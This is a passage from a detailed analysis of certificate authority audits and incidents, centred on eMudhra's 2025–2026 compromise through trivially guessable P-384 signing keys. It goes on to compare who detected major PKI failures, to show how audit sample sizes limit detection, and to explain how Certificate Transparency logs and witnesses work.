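The stricter rules have also produced incidents involving only late or incomplete paperwork. D-Trust (2026) reported itself for uploading its audit letters 12 days after the 92-day deadline. IdenTrust opened a new incident because its full report on an earlier one was late. Let's Encrypt (2026) had to report that its practice statement lacked an explicit promise to follow the root programs' policies.

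These reports have some value, since Camerfirma's late disclosures were an early sign of poor management. But they take up staff time and make the number of incidents a poor measure of danger. Mozilla counted roughly 160 incidents in the year before June 2025, ranging from broken revocation lists to certificates issued without proper domain checks. The CCADB advises readers to pay more attention to the quality of an authority's reports than to their number.

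Linting has probably done more to detect problems than any change to the audits, because it checks every certificate before anyone can misuse a faulty one. Public reporting of findings comes next, since it lets outsiders follow up on what an auditor noticed. The rules on fingerprints, dates and templates made audits easier to compare and harder to misread, but they gave auditors no new way to discover an intruder or a dishonest employee. The Detailed Controls Report could improve the auditors' work if they expect Mozilla to read it.

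## eMudhra, 2026: guessable signing keys at an audited authority

On 17 October 2026 a researcher who called himself Wayne told the main browser makers and eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, that he had the private keys of eight of eMudhra's intermediates. He did not need to break into anything, because eMudhra had generated the keys so badly in April 2025 that anyone could calculate them from the public certificates in less than a second. Browsers and other software trusted the certificates for more than 17 months, when most of the stricter audit rules were already in force.

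Hanno Böck, who develops badkeys, a tool that searches for weak cryptographic keys, wrote in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (2026) that no web certificate authority had previously suffered a full compromise of keys that could issue trusted certificates. In the earlier DigiNotar breach, the intruder could use the signing keys only through the company's own servers.

### A private key of 4

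The eight keys use elliptic-curve cryptography on a standard curve called P-384. Helme (2026) explains in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that the private key is a whole number *d*, which should be a random 384-bit number. That allows about 10¹¹⁵ possibilities. Everyone who uses the curve shares a fixed point on it, *G*. The public key is *d* × *G*, which means *d* copies of *G* added together under the curve's rule for adding points.

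A computer can calculate the public key from *d* quickly, even if *d* is enormous, by doubling repeatedly (*G*, 2*G*, 4*G*, 8*G* and so on) and adding up the results it needs. Nobody knows a comparably fast way to find *d* from the public key. The best general methods for an ordinary computer take about 2¹⁹² steps, or 6 × 10⁵⁷, which is far too many to carry out.

The first 47 of the 48 bytes in eMudhra's keys were zeros, so *d* was at most 255. An attacker could calculate 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate. Helme did this for all eight keys on a laptop.

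| What the intermediate could sign | *d* in version B | *d* in version C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary website certificates | 156 | 230 |
| Website certificates that name an organisation | 155 | 4 |
| Extended Validation website certificates | 115 | 56 |
| Code-signing certificates | 66 | 237 |

Q (2026), a social media user, published one of the certificates beside the coordinates of 4 × *G*, and the certificate's public key matched them digit for digit.

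The certificates otherwise looked normal. The point 4 × *G* is as valid as any other point on the curve, its coordinates are two long numbers that look random, and a private key of 4 produces signatures that verify correctly. Software that checks a certificate's format would therefore have found no fault, and the only way to discover the problem was to try small values of *d*. A single match would have been conclusive, because a properly generated key has only about a 1 in 10¹¹³ chance of being below 256.

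### What happened at the key ceremony

eMudhra generated the keys on 30 April 2025 in a key ceremony, the scripted procedure for creating signing keys. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's explanations from Mozilla's bug tracker. Some customers needed their certificates to come from data centres in the United States or Europe, so eMudhra meant to export the keys from the hardware security module that had created them. To do this safely, a module "wraps" a private key, meaning it encrypts the key for transport, and another module unwraps it on arrival.

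The company approved a change to its usual ceremony so it could rehearse these steps. Its script generated each key properly inside the module, wrapped it, unwrapped it and imported it again. This left two keys with the same label for each intermediate. The participants knew there were two keys but did not realise they were different. Staff then used the re-imported keys to request certificates. eMudhra's own authority signed the requests. Sectigo, the former Comodo business, also signed them in May 2025, which made the certificates valid under one of Sectigo's roots as well.

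At first eMudhra said that a flaw in the code had created a second, weaker set of keys. Krčmář's later Czech report, *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, says that eMudhra's own Python script had cut each private key down to a single byte. The eight key values fit this explanation because their average is 127, almost exactly what one would expect from random bytes, although eight values are too few to prove much. A byte of 0 would not have produced a usable key and would probably have caused an error that could have revealed the flaw, but the chance of at least one 0 among eight keys was only about 3%.

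Hochstein finds it ironic that a security requirement and a test helped create a security hole, and sees the case as a reminder that every added requirement makes a system more complex. That is true, but eMudhra could have rehearsed the export with throwaway keys. It also had an easy way to check the rehearsal, because a signing key that is transferred correctly keeps the same public key. Either nobody compared the public keys before and after, or nobody acted on the difference.

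### Blocking the keys

Wayne proved his claim by signing a short message with each of the eight private keys. Anyone could check the signatures against the certificates. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website set up to explain the incident, Chrome and Firefox blocked the intermediates the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. Mozilla announced the problem on 20 October and released an update that removed the eMudhra root above the intermediates.

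Removing that root was not enough, because Sectigo had also signed each intermediate, which gave it a second route to a trusted root. eMudhra and Sectigo both revoked the certificates, but many programs never check for revocation. Debian, Ubuntu, Go, Node.js and Python's package installer were among the projects that had to release updates.

*eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, relays the company's statement that it had found no evidence of misuse. This is weak reassurance, because an attacker could forge certificates without contacting eMudhra, leaving no trace in its logs. The public certificate logs are better evidence, since they contain no website certificates from these intermediates. Browsers that require logging would have rejected an unlogged forged certificate, but much other software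 does not check the logs. This protection also does not cover the two code-signing intermediates, because the logs that browsers require are for website certificates.

Ian Carroll, who also figured in the e-Tugra case, wrote on Mozilla's list that "the issue cannot be contained". After an ordinary key theft, investigators can try to establish when it happened and who might have the key. In this case, anyone who had looked at the certificates since April 2025 might have obtained the keys.

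### Questions about the remaining keys

On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that its board had decided to leave the global website certificate business. Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, described the company as one of the few Indian root authorities that the major browsers trusted.

The announcement did not end the dispute, because existing customers still relied on another eMudhra root, known as G1. The company maintained that it had handled the incident diligently. According to the Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026), Chrome's staff answered that being under scrutiny did not justify delayed replies, and Mozilla shared their concerns. Chrome's staff later wrote in the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*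 that eMudhra had not answered questions about its handling of keys "in ways that convincingly prove" the danger was limited to the eight known keys.

Chrome therefore decided to reject G1 certificates first logged after 16 November 2026 and to keep accepting older ones. It goes by a public log's timestamp, so eMudhra cannot get round the limit by backdating a certificate, as WoSign did in 2016. The Chrome Root Program said it might act sooner if it found further risks.

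Its doubts proved justified in November, when eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates that it had earlier declared unaffected (The Hacker News, *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise*, 2026). Their private keys were RSA, an older type, and were not easy to guess. But when eMudhra moved them between hardware modules, the same Python script had exposed them in an ordinary computer's memory, where malicious software or a dishonest administrator might have copied them. The company could not show that it had protected the keys throughout.

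The second group was probably more important to customers. eMudhra said only one of the first eight had ever gone into regular use, but Krčmář reports that some of the RSA intermediates had been issuing website and signing certificates. eMudhra said that it had replaced the affected customers' certificates or moved the customers elsewhere, and that it planned to stop issuing under G1. Microsoft also withdrew its trust that month, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

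The main bug report, Mozilla's *eMudhra: Private key compromise of Intermediate Certificates*, was still open on 10 November. By then Firefox users had reported that two Indian government websites would not load, and Mozilla had merged both complaints into the report.

webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) describes KPMG, Symantec's former auditor, as an independent external reviewer. The client again chose the reviewer, but this assignment is narrower than an annual audit and concerns a known failure. Its value will depend on whether KPMG examines every key the script handled, and on how much of the result eMudhra publishes.

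### When an auditor must watch a ceremony

Section 6.1.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements is stricter about two kinds of signing keys than about others: root keys, and the keys of an intermediate whose operator is independent of the root's operator. To generate either kind, the authority must follow a written script. It must also "have a Qualified Auditor witness the CA Key Pair generation process" or record all of it on video. In either case, an auditor must then report on whether the authority followed its procedure and on the controls that protected the key.

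The rule is milder if the intermediate belongs to the root's operator or an affiliated company. The standards then recommend, but do not require, that the authority use a script and have either a witness or a video. It does not need an auditor's report on the ceremony. The requirements for every key include generating it in a secure module, having more than one trusted person take part, and keeping a log.

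The milder rule, which recommended but did not require an auditor's presence at the ceremony, probably applied under eMudhra's own root. The certificate that Q published names eMudhra Technologies Limited, in India, as the issuer and eMudhra Inc, in the United States, as the holder, and the two are presumably affiliates.

Sectigo's signature changes the analysis because Sectigo and eMudhra are separate companies. The strict rule covers any key "used" for an independent operator's intermediate, which describes these keys from May 2025. Read literally, the rule would have required a witness or a video, together with an auditor's report, before Sectigo signed. eMudhra could argue that the rule governs how an authority generates a key, and that on 30 April the keys were for its own hierarchy. The literal reading makes more sense, because under eMudhra's reading any authority could avoid the strict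 rule by signing its intermediates with its own root first and asking another company to sign them later.

The wording leaves some doubt about whose duty this was, since "the CA" could mean the company that made the key or the one that signed the certificate. Either way, Sectigo had good reason to ask for the report, because it was using its own root to vouch for keys it had not seen generated. Its only technical evidence was the certificate request, which shows that the applicant holds the matching private key but not that the key was hard to guess.

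### What an auditor could have noticed

A witness might not have prevented the mistake. eMudhra had approved the change to its ceremony, and an auditor who only checked each step against the script would have seen the staff follow it. The fault was in the script's code, which a witness would not normally review line by line.

Still, the rehearsal ended with two keys under one label, and the participants knew it. A witness with some experience of hardware modules could have asked which key the certificates would use, and whether both had the same public key. Comparing them would have taken a minute. The auditor's report on a ceremony is supposed to cover the integrity of the key, so missing this would have been a failure of the audit and not just bad luck.

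The annual audit came later and had less information to work with. Under the root programs' deadlines, an audit covering 30 April 2025 was due no later than the end of July 2026, more than two months before Wayne's report. The software that checks audit letters could not have detected the problem, because a certificate's fingerprint matches whether its key is strong or weak.

All eight keys from the rehearsal were faulty, so sampling does not excuse missing the problem. An auditor who tested any one of them for small values would have found it. That test was necessary because eMudhra's certificates, unlike the faulty T-Systems ones, would have looked correct even to a careful reader.

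An auditor had a better chance of catching the fault in how eMudhra handled its RSA keys, because finding it required no mathematics. Protecting the authority's own keys is a central part of both audit schemes. An auditor who asked how eMudhra moved a key between modules and read the script could have seen that the key passed through an ordinary computer's memory. This was a weakness in the design, like DigiNotar's single Windows domain.

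### Four bug reports before the discovery

eMudhra's 2025 incidents had already drawn attention to the new intermediates. The earliest, Mozilla's *eMudhra: Delayed Publication of Issuing CA Certificates In CCADB*, concerns an issuing certificate that eMudhra generated on the day of the ceremony. The company had a week to record it in the CCADB and was two days late. It reported itself, and Mozilla closed the case about two months later. The process detected a small delay in the paperwork but not the far worse fault in what eMudhra had made that day.

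The second incident was a much better clue. Mozilla's *eMudhra: Invalid CRL signatures* reports that on 5 June 2025 a Mozilla monitoring service found invalid signatures on six of eMudhra's certificate revocation lists. An intermediate signs its list of revoked certificates with its private key, and software checks the signature with the public key in the intermediate's certificate. eMudhra had signed the six lists with the wrong private key.

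The two keys with the same label would explain this. If eMudhra's software picked the original, properly generated key, the signature would not match a certificate made from the re-imported key. The number of website intermediates with weak keys is also six, and Mozilla's report on the weak keys links to the earlier case. The two cases are therefore probably connected, but confirming this would require eMudhra's records.

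If the lists did come from these intermediates, the obvious repair made matters slightly worse, because to produce valid signatures eMudhra had to switch to the keys that matched the certificates, and those were the weak ones. An engineer who asked why the two keys differed, when the rehearsal should have produced identical ones, could have discovered the flaw 16 months before Wayne did.

Sectigo reported the bad signatures to eMudhra but got no reply to its first message, so it opened another bug report about the lack of reply. In its answer on Mozilla's tracker, eMudhra attributed the lack of reply to a gap in communication and process. It said the incident "did not involve certificate issuance or compromise" and that it had not stopped issuing certificates. Sectigo had signed the new intermediates only a few weeks earlier, so it was in a good position to ask what had gone wrong with their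 keys.

A later case, Mozilla's *eMudhra emSign PKI Services*, again concerned certificates entered late in the CCADB. One of them, created in July 2024, was for the authority directly above the weak intermediates. These incidents gave Mozilla reason to doubt eMudhra's record-keeping, but only the one about invalid signatures suggested a problem with the keys.

### The check that Böck did not add in time

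The closest anyone came to finding eMudhra's weak keys earlier was outside the audit system. In November 2025 Theo Buehler suggested that badkeys should test for elliptic-curve keys with very small private values. Böck agreed and wrote a script that generated keys with private values from 1 to 16 on the most common curves. The keys it generated on his laptop included one of eMudhra's, which had the private value 4.

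He was also regularly running badkeys on every certificate in the CCADB, including eMudhra's. If he had added his 16 values to the tool's list of known bad keys, the next automatic scan would have found the match. It would have caught only one of the eight keys, since the next smallest was 56, but that would have been enough to expose the problem.

Böck held back because he wanted a better method. A list needs an entry for every value, so it cannot cover a large range. In December the cryptographer Nadia Heninger suggested Pollard's kangaroo algorithm, which finds a number in a known range. The steps it takes are roughly twice the square root of the range's size, or about two million for a trillion values. The algorithm was too complicated to add quickly, and Böck spent the following months on a different weakness in RSA keys.

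The tool's list already contained test keys with the values 2 and 3, which Google had published for checking its own software. By 2022, Google's researchers had also developed a similar tool, paranoid_crypto, which included some checks for elliptic-curve keys, but Böck had overlooked these checks. Wayne found eMudhra's keys with a tool other than badkeys and said he had not seen Buehler's suggestion.

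Böck can hardly be blamed, since he was not responsible for checking certificate authorities. eMudhra, Sectigo, their auditors and the root programs all had a stronger duty to check and could have run the same test. It would also have taken little computation. The browsers' root programs trust about 3,000 intermediates, so trying all 255 values on each takes fewer than 800,000 steps.

Such a test would be most useful before an authority signs a new intermediate, with the root programs repeating it when the certificate enters the CCADB. It would find only weaknesses that somebody had already thought of, and it would have missed the exposed RSA keys. For those, the better remedy is to apply the strict rule in section 6.1.1.1 to every intermediate, and also whenever an authority later exports or copies a key. The auditor would then have to compare the public keys and examine the code that handles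 the private ones, as well as watch the staff follow the script.

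## Who found the failures, and why auditors seldom did

The researcher who found eMudhra's weak keys needed only its public certificates. Outsiders and browser makers also exposed most of the other serious failures described so far, including those at Symantec and WoSign. But these cases became famous because nobody stopped them earlier, so they may make auditors look worse than they are. Counts of more ordinary incidents can partly test that impression.

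### What researchers had counted by 2019

*A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, covers 379 incidents between 2001 and early 2019. They reviewed more than 1,300 entries on Mozilla's bug tracker, kept those with enough evidence of a failure, and added cases from other public sources. They recorded each incident's type, its cause and whether the authority had reported itself.

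| Type of incident | Incidents | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate fields that broke the Baseline Requirements | 146 | 34 |
| Faulty status servers or revocation lists | 39 | 6 |
| Wrong, misleading, late or missing audit reports | 25 | 1 |
| Undisclosed intermediates | 19 | 4 |
| Flaws that could have led to rogue certificates | 18 | 5 |
| Rogue certificates | 12 | 0 |
| Break-ins at an authority or its partner | 11 | 3 |
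| All types, including others | 379 | 67 |

Authorities reported about 18% of the incidents themselves, and none of those in which someone obtained a rogue certificate. The most common cause was a software bug (91 incidents), followed by authorities not knowing or misreading the rules (69). In another 52, the authority knew the rule but put its own business first.

Serrano and colleagues did not record whether an auditor had found each problem, so audits may have uncovered some of the other 312 incidents. They blamed the auditor rather than the authority for seven incidents. Self-reporting rose from 8% of incidents in 2017 to 31% in 2018.

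For their 2018 paper *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues wrote ZLint, a linter with 220 checks, and ran it on 240 million certificates that browsers trusted. They applied each rule only to certificates issued after that rule took effect. They found errors in about 12.4% of the certificates from 2012 and 0.02% of those from 2017.

A few large authorities accounted for most of the improvement. Let's Encrypt made errors in only 13 certificates out of 37 million, while nearly half of the organisations in the data made errors in at least 10% of their certificates. Eighteen organisations made an error in every certificate, so any audit that sampled even one of their certificates would have had an error in its sample.

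ZLint could check 327,000 certificates an hour on one processor core, enough to test all 61 million certificates then valid in about eight days. But linters can be wrong too. An erratum to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* withdrew the high error rates reported for seven organisations, after D-Trust and Microsec pointed out that the software was at fault. The divide between large and small authorities has lasted. *Investigating the Health State of X.509 Digital Certificates* (2024) tested 30 million certificates from April 2024 and found very few errors of form at well-known authorities, and significantly more at lesser-known ones.

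### Newer counts and how to read them

The largest recent count comes from a public dashboard that covers 1,690 incidents on Mozilla's tracker between 2014 and 2025. *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, an Unmitigated Risk blog post about the dashboard, reports that root programs found 52% of the incidents, automated outside tools 14%, and the authorities themselves 9%. The remaining quarter includes incidents found by independent researchers and everyone else, so auditors found at most a quarter and probably far fewer, unless the dashboard credits some of the auditors' findings to the authorities.

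The 9% is hard to reconcile with the 31% that Serrano and colleagues found for 2018 alone. The two counts probably measure different things, since an authority can report a problem that somebody else noticed. The 52% is an average over many years. In 2025, Chrome's staff took part in only 18% of cases and Mozilla's in 8%, so root programs are very unlikely to have found half of that year's incidents.

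The post also reports that governance failures, such as breaches of an authority's own policy and missed disclosure deadlines, grew from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Auditors should be well placed to find these failures, because they read the policies and see the dates.

Even so, audits make up a small part of Mozilla's own lists. Of 136 incidents open at some point between January and 20 May 2024, Mozilla put six under "Audit Delays and Findings", a category that includes both auditors' discoveries and late audits. In its summary for the year to mid-2025, Mozilla gave audits one of seven headings, but that section was about audit reports that had omitted certificates.

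Ben Wilson (2026) used AI to look for the causes of the incidents in 141 reports for his *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*. He found two main weaknesses: authorities published inaccurate compliance information, and they had not fully built some of their documented rules into their software. A reader pointed out that Mozilla files security vulnerabilities in a separate part of the tracker, which outsiders may be unable to see. Wilson confirmed that his review had not covered that part, so a count like his can miss some of the most dangerous incidents.

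Incident reports now have a field for the source of the disclosure, so a simple way to code who found a failure is to credit whoever is listed there. In a 2025 report, for example, Certigna, a French authority, listed its competitor Sectigo. But the field records how a problem became public, and someone else may have noticed it first. An authority that checks its systems after reading about a competitor's mistake can describe the result as self-reported. Counting incidents also gives a document uploaded late the same weight as a stolen key.

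### Eighteen failures compared

The table below applies a stricter rule to the main cases covered so far. The finder is the first person or organisation known to have recognised the problem, other than those who caused it. The time undetected runs from the start of the failure to that discovery.

| Failure | Time undetected | Audit status | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar: false certificates | 9 days for the first; 7 weeks for Google's | Valid ETSI certificate | DigiNotar's own test; a user in Iran |
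| Symantec: test certificates | Over 6 years | WebTrust | Google |
| Symantec: partners without audits | Unknown | Qualified WebTrust opinion | KPMG, the auditor |
| CrossCert: test certificates | Over 4 years for the oldest | Unqualified WebTrust opinions | Andrew Ayer, a researcher |
| Certsuperior: poor access control | Unknown | Qualified WebTrust opinion | Deloitte, the auditor |
| WoSign: flawed domain checks | About 3 months for the port flaw | WebTrust report naming other faults | A researcher; an applicant |
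| WoSign: backdating | At least 6 months | WebTrust report naming other faults | Mozilla and outside researchers |
| French Treasury: traffic inspection | Unknown | Unclear | Google |
| India's NIC: false certificates | 7 days | Indian government scheme | Google |
| CNNIC: intermediate for MCS | Under 3 weeks | CNNIC audited, MCS not | Google |
| US Federal PKI: unintended trust | About 7 years | Symantec audited, parts of the network not | Eric Mill, a technologist |
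| T-Systems: wrongly encoded field | About 9 months | Valid ETSI certificate | Unclear |
| Camerfirma: invalid domain names | Unknown | WebTrust | Researchers |
| Camerfirma: revoked certificates reported as good | Unknown | Qualified WebTrust opinion | AUREN, the auditor |
| e-Tugra: exposed internal tools | Nearly 5 weeks, by its own account | ETSI audit three months earlier | Ian Carroll, a researcher |
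| Entrust: roots left out of an audit | 9 months | The audit report was itself faulty | Entrust and Deloitte, its auditor |
| certSIGN: test certificates outside normal registration | Unknown | ETSI audit | LSTI, the auditor |
| eMudhra: guessable keys | Over 17 months | Under regular audit | A researcher called Wayne |

Outsiders and browser makers found 11 of the 18 failures without an auditor's help. Auditors found four on their own, and Deloitte found a fifth together with Entrust. No auditor was the first to find a false certificate for somebody else's domain or a key that an outsider could use.

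These 18 are not a random sample, because a failure that an auditor catches early rarely becomes a famous case. But other sources show the same pattern. SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures* begins in 2008 with Mike Zusman, who got a certificate for Microsoft's live.com from Thawte by registering an email address that Thawte wrongly accepted as proof of control. Zusman also exploited a flaw in StartCom's website that year. Unmitigated Risk's *CA Misissuance* discusses a more recent case, in which outsiders identified a long-running fault in DigiCert's checks of domain control.

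### Failures outside the period or the scope

Annual audits are slow to report failures. If a failure happens on the first day of a 12-month audit period, the root programs may not receive the auditor's report for 15 months, because the authority has three months after the period ends to file it. Google, by contrast, found the false certificates from India's NIC within a week. DigiNotar's intruder arrived eight months after the auditors' visit, and e-Tugra said its tools went online two months after its audit.

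Symantec's staff made improper test certificates for more than six years, through several annual audits. Something other than timing must have kept auditors from seeing failures that lasted this long.

One possible reason auditors missed failures is that their audits did not cover the right systems. CrossCert's auditor examined three of the five intermediates from which CrossCert could issue, and no auditor looked at the systems behind Symantec's two NTT DoCoMo intermediates until the 2015–2016 audits. According to *What's Wrong with the Bylaws*, Sleevi's 2018 slides for the CA/Browser Forum, a WebTrust audit starts from particular root certificates and management's claims about them, whereas an ETSI audit starts from the organisation and covers every authority it operates.

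The European approach should therefore be less likely to overlook an unlisted intermediate. Its scope is still limited, and may not have covered e-Tugra's customer portal, which sold another authority's certificates.

### How much a larger sample helps

If *k* of an authority's *N* records are faulty, each random draw misses them with a probability of about 1 − *k*/*N*. By the formula given earlier for samples of certificates, the chance that *n* draws include at least one faulty record is about

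1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ.

The exact chance is slightly higher, because an auditor does not draw the same record twice. The table uses CrossCert's 127 test certificates as an example, in a hypothetical set of 10,000 records. It also shows the chance if the auditor recognises a faulty record only half the time, which replaces *k* with *k*/2, and the chance if just one record is faulty.

| Sample size | 127 faulty, all recognised | 127 faulty, half recognised | 1 faulty |
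|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27% | 15% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 72% | 47% | 1% |
| 300 | 98% | 85% | 3% |

All of the 127 fell outside the audited year, so the real *k* was zero and a sample of any size would have missed them. If they had been among the records, a sample of 300, instead of the auditor's 25, would almost certainly have included at least one.

Auditors can sample only records that are in the file and fall within the audit period, so sample size is often not the main limit on what they find. Serrano and colleagues attributed only two of their 379 incidents to faulty certificates that were not in the auditor's sample. That figure is probably too low, since few incident reports explain why an audit missed something, but it does not support the idea that larger samples would have prevented most failures.

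A larger sample is more likely to catch rare faults, but even a sample of 300 certificates would miss a single false one among 10,000 about 97% of the time.

### Procedures and the records behind them

Even an auditor who samples a record that shows a failure may miss it because they are checking for something else. Sleevi described WebTrust as a test of management's account and ETSI as mainly a test of the system's design, so auditors are not looking for false certificates under either scheme. An auditor who only compared eMudhra's key ceremony with its script, for example, would have found nothing wrong.

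Wilson's 2026 review suggests that this problem is common. If an authority has copied a rule into its policy but not into its software, an auditor who reads the policy will be satisfied while the software keeps breaking the rule. To catch this, the auditor would have to submit an improper request and see whether the system refused it.

Sleevi also argued that people expected too much of audits. He said Microsoft began requiring them in 2001 because of worries about legal liability. Mozilla added public review of each applicant because it expected audits alone to be inadequate. He thought that anyone who relied on an audit to decide whether an authority was trustworthy was misusing the system. This is a fair defence of an auditor who failed to foresee a break-in, but a poor one of CrossCert's auditor, who accepted management's claim that it properly authenticated applicants even though the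 audit criteria covered authentication.

Auditors also depend on the records they receive. WoSign and Comodo did not tell their auditors about known incidents, and DigiNotar's intruder could edit the logs. Records can also be incomplete by accident. In 2026 the certificate authority Certainly reported that 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their expected log entries. Its logging system had failed to keep up while Certainly was issuing about 300 certificates a second, nearly all of them in a load test.

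An auditor who sampled from that log could not have picked a certificate with no entries in it. The auditor would have found the gap by starting from a list of issued certificates and looking for the matching entries. Such a list is more useful if it comes from a source other than the authority, such as the public certificate logs.

Some records prove little even when complete. A domain's owner can publish a DNS record that names the authorities allowed to issue certificates for it, and since 2017 authorities have had to check this record before issuing. But the copy an authority keeps is normally unsigned and has no validity dates. Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* that nobody can later use this copy to prove or disprove that the authority respected the owner's wishes.

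The researchers made their own records instead. Over two weeks in June 2024, they collected 4.6 million different certificates from public logs and looked up the domain owners' instructions as soon as each certificate appeared. They found that GoDaddy had misread some instructions, treating permission to issue wildcard certificates, which cover all of a domain's subdomains, as permission to issue ordinary ones. GoDaddy confirmed the fault. An auditor who relied on GoDaddy's own copies could also have found this misreading, but could not have ruled out that someone had altered the copies.

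### What auditors can see from the inside

No one can tell from public certificates who can enter the room where an authority keeps its keys. Auditors did find weaknesses in internal controls like this, such as unreviewed logs, missing physical security records and overdue background checks at Symantec, and poor access control at Certsuperior.

Let's Encrypt's *Failure to Document Analysis of Detected Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the certificate authority left a critical vulnerability unrepaired for more than 96 hours. The network security rules allow this if another safeguard prevents an attack and the authority documents its reasoning. Let's Encrypt had the safeguard but had not documented its reasoning. It discovered this minor lapse itself. An auditor could have found it by comparing scan results with the file of explanations, but nobody without access to those records could have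 known.

In the table of cases, auditors found four failures on their own, and three of these were similarly hidden from the public. The exception was Camerfirma's status server, which anyone could have tested by querying it about a revoked certificate. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on a large scale, querying authorities' status servers repeatedly for three weeks, and the servers of 73 organisations failed every time.

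Internal weaknesses make the worst failures possible. A root program that dropped audits and relied on public data would lose its only regular source of information about these weaknesses. It would notice a breach like DigiNotar's only after the intruder had started using the certificates.

### Failures that leave no public trace

Auditors could reply that all these counts leave out their successes. An authority may fix a fault because an audit is approaching, or after a private conversation with the auditor, without anyone filing a bug report. Some evidence supports them. AENOR refused to certify Camerfirma until it had resolved major non-conformities, and Deloitte's findings led Certsuperior to repair its access controls within 90 days. Until recently, European assessors kept minor findings confidential. Serrano and colleagues suspected authorities that never reported their own incidents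 of concealing dozens of them, and auditors may have known of some.

The measurements by Kumar and colleagues are also weak evidence that audits deterred errors. The number of faulty certificates fell from 240,943 among those issued in 2013 to 35,419 among those issued in 2015, while the total number issued more than doubled. Mozilla's deadline for Baseline Requirements audits was in February 2014, and the first widely used public linter, Amazon's certlint, appeared only in early 2016. Public linters therefore cannot explain this part of the fall, and the new audits may have contributed to it. But the fall could also have come from the Baseline Requirements themselves, which were new, from researchers' scans of the internet for certificates, which began in 2010, or from a large authority correcting one repeated error, which could have removed thousands of faults at once.

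The Gujarat experiment suggests that audits can deter, but less well under the usual arrangement, in which the client pays the auditor. Certificate authorities also pay their auditors, and the audits did not deter Symantec or Camerfirma from repeating the same kinds of mistakes.

A lack of reported failures can also mean that the auditors missed them. Unmitigated Risk describes a bug that went unnoticed for seven and a half years, and warns that a report of no harm may mean only that nobody else had found the gap. eMudhra's record would have looked much better in September 2026 than it did a month later.

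Public reports of audit findings should make the quiet corrections easier to count. Deterred failures are harder to count because they never happened. A root program could estimate them by choosing some authorities at random for an extra, unannounced audit each year and comparing their later error rates with those of the rest.

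## How public logs show what a signer has signed

Andrew Ayer found CrossCert's test certificates by searching public logs, and Google used the same logs to show that Symantec had undercounted its own test certificates. Neither needed access to internal records. The main browsers reject a website certificate unless it carries proof that its issuer submitted it to public logs, so an authority has to disclose its certificates for them to work in those browsers. Anyone can read every log entry at any time, without waiting for a yearly audit that examines only a sample.

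### From submission to refusal

Before it issues a website certificate, an authority normally creates a pre-certificate. This contains the same information, but browsers do not accept it. The authority sends the pre-certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which records the time and commits the log to adding the entry, usually within 24 hours. The authority copies the timestamps into the final certificate and signs it.

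When a browser receives the certificate, it checks the timestamps' signatures against a built-in list of logs. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz and Künnemann, 2026) reports that Chrome, Firefox and Safari require timestamps from two different log operators, and a third timestamp if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. Each browser trusts only seven or eight operators. An intruder who signs a false certificate must therefore send it to the logs before these browsers will accept it, and the site's owner can then see it.

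The browser relies on the timestamp, which records the log operator's promise to add the entry. It does not check that the entry was added, because checking would slow the connection and show the operator which site the user was visiting.

### A billion entries and a proof of 960 bytes

A log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes. The log's hash function turns data of any length into a 32-byte code, called a hash, and nobody knows how to find two inputs that give the same hash. The log hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until a single hash remains at the top. Changing or removing any entry would change the top hash. The log regularly signs the latest top hash, producing a statement called a tree head or checkpoint.

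An inclusion proof shows that a log contains a particular entry. To prove that a log of eight entries contains entry 3, the log supplies three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash equals the signed top hash, entry 3 is in the log.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Sending the hashes of all the entries instead would take about 34 gigabytes.

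A consistency proof shows that a log has only added entries since an earlier tree head. If the log grows from 2³⁰ entries to 2³¹, the old tree becomes the left half of the new one. The log supplies the hash of the right half, and the verifier checks that combining it with the old top hash produces the new top hash. Other sizes take more hashes but work on the same principle. A log that had altered an old entry could not produce such a proof.

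Neither proof shows that a certificate is correct. A log would accept WoSign's certificate for github.com just as it would accept a genuine one. Finding false certificates is the job of monitors, which download every entry, check that the log is consistent and look for particular domain names. Anyone can run a monitor, and some companies run one as a service that alerts website owners to new certificates. The owner has to judge whether each certificate is genuine, because only the owner knows which ones it ordered. An attacker may have been using a false certificate for hours by the time the owner sees it, and the browser will keep accepting it until somebody revokes or blocks it.

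### Dishonest logs and who can be blamed

A dishonest log can sign a timestamp for a certificate and never add it to the tree. Browsers will accept the certificate, but monitors will not find it. A log can also keep two trees and show one to its intended victims and the other to monitors. Each tree can grow consistently, so nobody will notice unless people who have seen different trees compare their tree heads.

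Witnesses can make this comparison routine. *Transparency*, the documentation for the ArmoredWitness device, describes how it watches public logs, checks that each new tree head is consistent with all the earlier ones it has seen, and adds its own signature. If software requires signatures from several independent witnesses, its users can be fairly sure that everyone else sees the same log.

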